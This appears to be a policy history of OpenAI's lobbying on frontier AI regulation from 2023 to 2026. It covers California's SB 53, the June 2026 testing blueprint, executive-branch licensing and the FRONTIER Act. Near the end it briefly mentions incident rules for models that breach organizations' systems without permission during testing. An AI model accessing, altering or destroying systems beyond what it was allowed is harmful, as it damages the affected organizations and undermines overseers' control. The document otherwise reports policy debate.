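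Marcus (2025) was harsher in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*. He had testified beside Altman in 2023 and believed him, but now wrote that he probably shouldn't have. His explanation was that Altman is "phenomenal at reading the room" and tells people what they want to hear. He cited OpenAI's lobbying to weaken the EU's AI Act while Altman was calling for regulation in Washington.

Mowshowitz called the testimony "the final form of Altman's pivot to jingoism and opposing all meaningful regulation". That overstates his opposition, given his answers to Schatz and Klobuchar, though none of the rules he accepted was specific enough to burden OpenAI much. The same post contains a milder guess, possibly from Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher quoted there, that Altman was trying to represent his business and fit in with the mood.

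These explanations are compatible, but OpenAI lobbied against parts of the EU's law in 2022 and opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, when Joe Biden was still president and DeepSeek had not yet released R1. Its resistance to specific binding rules therefore cannot be mainly a response to Trump or DeepSeek, and commercial interest seems a better explanation. Politics may explain why OpenAI was more open about its position in 2025. Kwon's 2024 letter had left out licensing, while Altman now rejected prior approval at a hearing whose chairman plainly wanted him to. Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Brad Smith of Microsoft agreed with his answer.

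### The letter to Newsom

By the summer, California was considering SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to SB 1047. On August 11, Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked Newsom to treat frontier developers as compliant with the state's requirements if they signed "a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU's Code of Practice, or entered a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. The code is a voluntary document that sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The agency Lehane had in mind was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the new name of the US AI Safety Institute.

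Lehane wrote that this would avoid duplication, and that the federal and European frameworks allowed for tests a state could not do itself, including those that need sensitive information and national security expertise. He repeated the argument that Chinese companies would ignore state laws and benefit from the burden those laws put on American companies. He also wanted California to exempt smaller developers. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned of a "CEQA for AI innovation", a reference to the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, which it said had made housing much harder to build.

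OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the EU code, and it had already committed to having CAISI evaluate its models' national security capabilities. If California had accepted these conditions, OpenAI would presumably have met both immediately, though either would have been enough.

According to Lehane, the EU code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering. A testing agreement with CAISI would have covered much less, because evaluating dangerous capabilities does not protect whistleblowers or inform the public about a company's safety practices. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a post on the blog nomadsvagabonds, argued that preemption is justifiable only when the federal standard is at least as protective as the state's, and that relying on voluntary commitments was "simply an attempt to escape regulation altogether". This criticism seems right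 about a CAISI agreement but too strong when applied to the EU code.

### SB 53 and OpenAI's part in it

SB 53 was already a much weaker bill than SB 1047. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill's main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarizing their risk assessments and describing how far outside evaluators were involved. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

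Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The bill protects whistleblowers and prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It does not set a safety standard that models must meet or require official approval before a release.

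Late amendments weakened the bill further by removing independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* commented that these changes made OpenAI's complaints about regulation "stifling innovation" look even weaker. The bill did allow the Office of Emergency Services to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that met certain conditions, which partly met OpenAI's wish for harmonization, but this provision did not cover a company's private testing agreement.

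Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29 (California Governor's Office, 2025). Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI opposed the bill. GovTech listed Meta and OpenAI among its "largest and most vocal opponents". *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025), a news report republished on the blog meetrajeshwar, said that neither company had publicly opposed it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Kwon said in October that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted "comments for harmonization with other standards".

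Kwon is probably right that OpenAI never formally opposed SB 53. The September 11 summary of positions from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed two trade groups as opponents, three more that would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it, and Anthropic as a supporter, but did not mention OpenAI. Still, "comments for harmonization" is a generous description of the August letter, which did not name the bill and whose proposal would have let OpenAI satisfy it by keeping commitments it had already made. Kwon also did not say that OpenAI supported the bill, and the letter would be poor evidence that it did.

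Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 and was now at Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, made a more serious accusation. After Newsom signed SB 53, Calvin revealed that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinnertime with a subpoena from OpenAI, and he accused the company of intimidation. He wrote in a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* that he had kept quiet until then to avoid distracting from the bill. OpenAI had issued the subpoena in its lawsuit with Elon Musk, and Kwon justified it by pointing to Encode's support for Musk in that case. Kwon also said that using a sheriff was standard procedure.

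Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, another nonprofit, received a similar demand. In Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025), he said OpenAI had practically asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring. Because the demand was about the restructuring, it is weak evidence of what OpenAI wanted to happen to SB 53.

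OpenAI's next federal submission is better evidence. On October 27, four weeks after SB 53 was signed, Lehane (2025) wrote to the White House science office again, mostly about energy and manufacturing. He also asked the government to work with Congress on liability protections for companies that partnered with CAISI, such as preemption of state laws "that focus on frontier model security and safety". He did not name SB 53, but it was such a law, and his proposal could have exempted any company that joined the voluntary program from it.

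Lehane left some subjects to the states, which he said could be "laboratories for democracy" on child safety, AI education and workforce training. He also said more about federal rules than in March. He said any future regulation should set objectives instead of prescribing designs, protect companies that followed recognized standards, and expire unless renewed. But he wrote that national standards for frontier models were "still nascent" and that regulation should not get ahead of them. Under his proposal, testing by CAISI would remain voluntary.

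## 2026: OpenAI backs mandatory testing but not a government power to block release

In October 2025, OpenAI still wanted federal testing of frontier models to be voluntary. By June 2026 it was asking Congress to require testing before the most capable models reached the public, along with annual audits and incident reports, but it did not want the government testers to be able to stop a release. That month the Trump administration began restricting releases without a licensing law.

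### Reverse federalism

OpenAI again supported mandatory rules, this time through state laws. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, calls the plan "reverse federalism," in which large states pass similar laws on frontier safety and Congress later turns them into one national standard. He explained it in May in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, when the industry's push to override state AI laws had stalled in Congress. Lehane said California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate anyway and the only question was "what kind" of regulation they would choose.

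His model was data privacy, where technology lobbyists had helped pass nearly identical laws in many states while Congress failed to pass one. Politico noted that privacy advocates widely saw those laws as giveaways to the industry, particularly because they did not let people sue over violations.

OpenAI wants other states to model their laws on those of California, New York and Illinois. California's SB 53 set the basic disclosure rules, and New York's RAISE Act, which passed late in 2025, largely copied them. Illinois's SB 315 adds mandatory third-party audits. California legislators had dropped independent audits from SB 53 shortly before passing it, so OpenAI could have asked Illinois to leave them out too. Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, told Politico that he had expected the company to do so. He was pleasantly surprised, and thought its approach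 in Illinois looked like "a deliberate reset" after lobbying that had seemed haphazard.

Calvin said OpenAI had worked to weaken SB 53 and had watered down the RAISE Act by pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to align it with California's law. Lehane said OpenAI had been especially successful in shaping both laws through the governors. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one stakeholder had engineered the governor's decisions.

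Any reset was very recent. In April, about a month before it endorsed SB 315, OpenAI backed another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would limit when people could sue developers over disasters such as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the bill would protect developers that had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports.

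OpenAI also wanted limits on what states could add. In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) named three essential elements: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. Lehane warned against "mission creep", meaning states managing major national security risks or conducting highly technical reviews. Jason Kwon had made a similar argument against SB 1047 in 2024, but OpenAI now accepted state laws as long as they resembled each other.

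### The June blueprint

On June 2, OpenAI published its plan for the federal half of the strategy, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which asked Congress to start from the three state laws and go beyond them. Developers would have to evaluate their models for severe risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. They would also have to publish safety frameworks and reports, with redactions, secure unreleased model weights, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents involving deployed models. Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year. OpenAI wanted "enforceable consequences" for violations but proposed no penalty amounts, and it opposed "blanket safe harbors" from liability.

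The federal evaluation would work as follows:

1. Congress gives CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, a permanent legal basis, more money, faster hiring and access to classified computing.
2. Once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models must go through a CAISI evaluation before public release.
3. CAISI tests the model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends ways to reduce the risks. It cannot approve or block the release.
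4. The developer decides whether to release the model, and publishes the findings and its response to them.
5. If CAISI misses a deadline set in the statute, for example because it lacks staff or hardware, the developer may release the model without penalty.

Organizations certified by CAISI would also periodically examine the leading developers, including the models they use only internally. These examinations would serve part of the purpose of the development license discussed in 2023. Federal agencies could not use a frontier model that had not been evaluated, though they could apparently still use one with poor results.

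Once the federal framework was in place, Congress would preempt state laws that dealt with "the same frontier safety risks". OpenAI (2026) repeated this condition in a policy agenda the next day. Unlike the preemption Lehane had sought in 2025, this preemption would come with binding federal rules.

In Washington the same week, Altman urged lawmakers to put more money into the Commerce Department's testing and to hire specialists in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. He also urged them to reject any proposal requiring developers to get federal approval before a launch. The Next Web interpreted this as an argument for keeping testing voluntary, which cannot be right, because the blueprint asked for mandatory evaluations. Altman was willing to have the government test every leading model as long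 as it could not block a model's release.

The blueprint gives little argument for stopping at mandatory testing. OpenAI wrote that evaluations should not discourage "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing models in stages and learning from their use, and that several sources of expertise were better than "a single institutional gatekeeper". Delay is a real concern for a company that releases models often. The second argument supports having more than one evaluator, but a government could consult several and still make the final decision.

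### What happens when a model fails

Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, annotated the blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). She argued that under these rules "mandatory" testing becomes "closer to 'advisory'". If CAISI finds that a model could help someone build a biological weapon and the developer disagrees, the developer can still release the model. It must publish the finding, which may hurt its reputation, and it may be liable if people are harmed. Khan thought this was workable for most risks but not for catastrophic ones, because liability cannot undo a catastrophe.

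Khan also criticized the deadline because CAISI would miss it most often when overloaded, and the requirement would be weakest at those times. A House draft bill implied funding of roughly $100 million a year, and Khan expected shortages mainly of experts, whom the companies can pay more, and of classified facilities. She suggested giving CAISI a limited extension instead of letting the release go ahead automatically.

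She also worried about the order of events. There are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, the blueprint does not define "severe risk", and there are few qualified auditors. Congress could pass preemption in a day, while CAISI might need years to build what is missing. If Congress passed preemption first, SB 53 would stop applying before the federal system could replace it. OpenAI had written that preemption should come with a comprehensive framework "in place", but a framework could meet that condition on paper long before CAISI was able to test anything.

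Khan also objected that CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it was measuring, which would let those companies influence what counts as dangerous even if the agency wrote the final text. She thought there were few enough frontier developers, about five, that government staff could do the assessments themselves instead of certifying private firms that the developers would pay.

Eight days after the blueprint, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modeled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. OpenAI's refusal to support such a power was therefore not shared by the whole industry.

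Zvi Mowshowitz was more favorable in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, where he called the blueprint "a highly reasonable document, well exceeding expectations" and said he would seriously consider a law along those lines. The lack of a government veto over releases bothered him less than it did Khan. If a test came back "flashing red", he expected the national security agencies and the White House to intervene, even without statutory authority, and he expected the companies to cooperate.

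Mowshowitz worried about what Congress would do with the proposal. He thought million-dollar fines would mean little to companies of this size, and that federal officials might enforce the law selectively or not at all. He considered the state laws already weak and expected negotiators to weaken them further. He would accept Congress displacing state rules on the specific subjects a federal law covered, such as audits and transparency. But if Congress displaced all state rules on frontier risk and then never legislated again, he thought states would be unable to fill the gaps. He reported that Calvin also liked much of the blueprint but was extremely wary of giving up the states' role.

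Preemption drew the same objection in Congress. Two days after the blueprint, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the bill turned the current floor for state laws "into a federal ceiling".

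Dean Ball, the policy analyst who had found OpenAI's 2025 preemption request confusing, had the opposite worry, that testing would turn into licensing. In a comment that Mowshowitz quoted, Ball said the way to prevent this was to have CAISI, a civilian agency, do the testing "in primarily non-classified ways". If security agencies test models in secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a company delayed a release by choice or because officials told it to. The blueprint only partly fits Ball's description, since OpenAI also asked for CAISI to have classified computing and data.

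### Licensing without a license

Ball was responding to an executive order President Trump signed at the start of June. Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* that the order asked developers to give the government up to 30 days with a frontier model before release. An earlier version had asked for 90 days. According to Lawfare, calls from former White House AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders reportedly stopped a planned signing ceremony, and one concern was that voluntary review could become licensing. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Altman publicly supported the order, although it put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating risks and OpenAI wanted CAISI in that role.

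The concern proved justified within weeks. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Conner's Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Two weeks later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let some companies and agencies use one of them, Mythos, after he "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*, 2026). On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that under pressure from the administration it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). The same day, *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post by the Foundation for American Innovation, called the order a de facto "involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

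Officials rejected that description. When CNBC reported in July that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models, a White House official replied that it did not provide approvals for private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). In early August the administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only. In October Conner wrote that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

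These events support Mowshowitz's prediction that the government would act without a statute. They offer less support for Ball's remedy of putting evaluations in a civilian agency. The Commerce Secretary, whose department also houses CAISI, decided on access to Mythos and did not need classified testing to do so. Civilian evaluations may be more open, but the government can still use other powers against a release.

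OpenAI has taken part in the arrangement while asking for clearer rules. In July, Lehane wrote that an "undefined federal process" would not produce a coherent system, though he praised the administration's work on one. OpenAI submitted Astra, a model it rated "critical" for cyber capabilities, for government review before releasing it. Altman stressed to Axios that the review was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it" (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*). He also said he had expected Congress to establish a basic framework after his 2023 testimony.

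### The September post

On September 9, OpenAI made its most urgent request for legislation since 2023. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" and wanted Congress to pass it before adjourning. The rules would apply to the handful of laboratories with the most capable systems, not to startups or researchers. He wrote that OpenAI would support serious bills even if they were "not exactly what we would have designed".

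Until Congress acted, states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar". Lehane endorsed four California bills that were on their way to Newsom:

- SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organizations to assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence and transparency.
- SB 1119 would protect children and teenagers who use companion chatbots, through measures such as age checks, parental controls and audits.
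- AB 1864 would make companies that sell synthetic DNA or the equipment to produce it follow federal screening standards.

OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of these bills, but Lehane wrote that it had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities". He did not say which bills. As evidence, he cited Astra and research showing that AI agents could do some tasks that take skilled researchers several days. SB 813 is probably the clearest concession, because in July he had warned states against highly technical reviews. He still preferred federal assessments but said California could help establish the rules in the meantime.

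The post also went further than the blueprint on incidents. In June, OpenAI had proposed reports on deployed models. Lehane now wanted developers to notify any organization whose security a model had breached without permission during development or testing, if the model had materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or data. That rule would cover cases like the Hugging Face hack. He wrote that OpenAI had advocated it in California. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reported that the company had asked the state to toughen a law it once fought, presumably SB 53. Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, which is true of 2026 but not of the months before the bill passed.

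Some coverage overstated what OpenAI asked for. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* listed "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among the demands. In the post, the gate is a check OpenAI had introduced for Astra, which the model had to pass before wider use inside the company. Lehane did not ask Congress to require it of anyone. He wanted governments to agree on standards for when development should slow or stop, but for now OpenAI would decide this itself. Six days later Altman wrote that the company would slow AI down without waiting for Congress, and that pacing did not mean stopping (Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*).

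The Next Web also pointed out that large laboratories already did everything on the list, so a federal law would add little to their costs but a good deal to a smaller rival's. Lehane's exemption for companies nowhere near the frontier partly answers this objection, but a company about to reach the frontier would still have to pay for audits and evaluations while trying to catch up.

### Brockman's super PAC and the FRONTIER Act

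OpenAI's support for state laws is in tension with the political spending of its president, Greg Brockman. He is one of the main funders of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that campaigns against state AI rules and wants a national framework to override them. OpenAI was citing the RAISE Act as a model for the country, but Politico reported that by May the super PAC had spent well over $1 million against the law's lead sponsor, who was running for Congress.

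The money is Brockman's, not the company's, as The Next Web noted, and Lehane's posts in July and September do not mention the super PAC. The two efforts also share a goal, since OpenAI wants federal law to eventually replace the state frontier safety laws. But a legislator in another state considering a similar bill has to weigh OpenAI's endorsement against the risk of a campaign that its president helps pay for. Mowshowitz had welcomed the blueprint partly on the condition that the PACs OpenAI supports adopt the same position.

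On September 15, Lehane told a roundtable of lawmakers that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues had introduced in July. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the company's first support for a federal mandate for third-party assessment. OpenAI had already asked for such a mandate in the June blueprint, but it had not yet backed a provision in a bill that would create one.

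The bill would require annual audits of developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also need a verification organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, to continuously assess whether they were keeping catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. This license would not apply to the developer or its model. States could not impose new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties of their own for catastrophic risks from frontier AI.

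The bill would also give the Commerce Secretary a power that the blueprint left out: to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A suspension could last up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and up to 90 days, renewable, on a final one. The developer could request a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could also challenge it in court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds, which might appeal to companies that had spent the summer under informal restrictions. Developers would still not need permission to release a model. Lehane's support for the audits does not establish that OpenAI would accept the suspension power.
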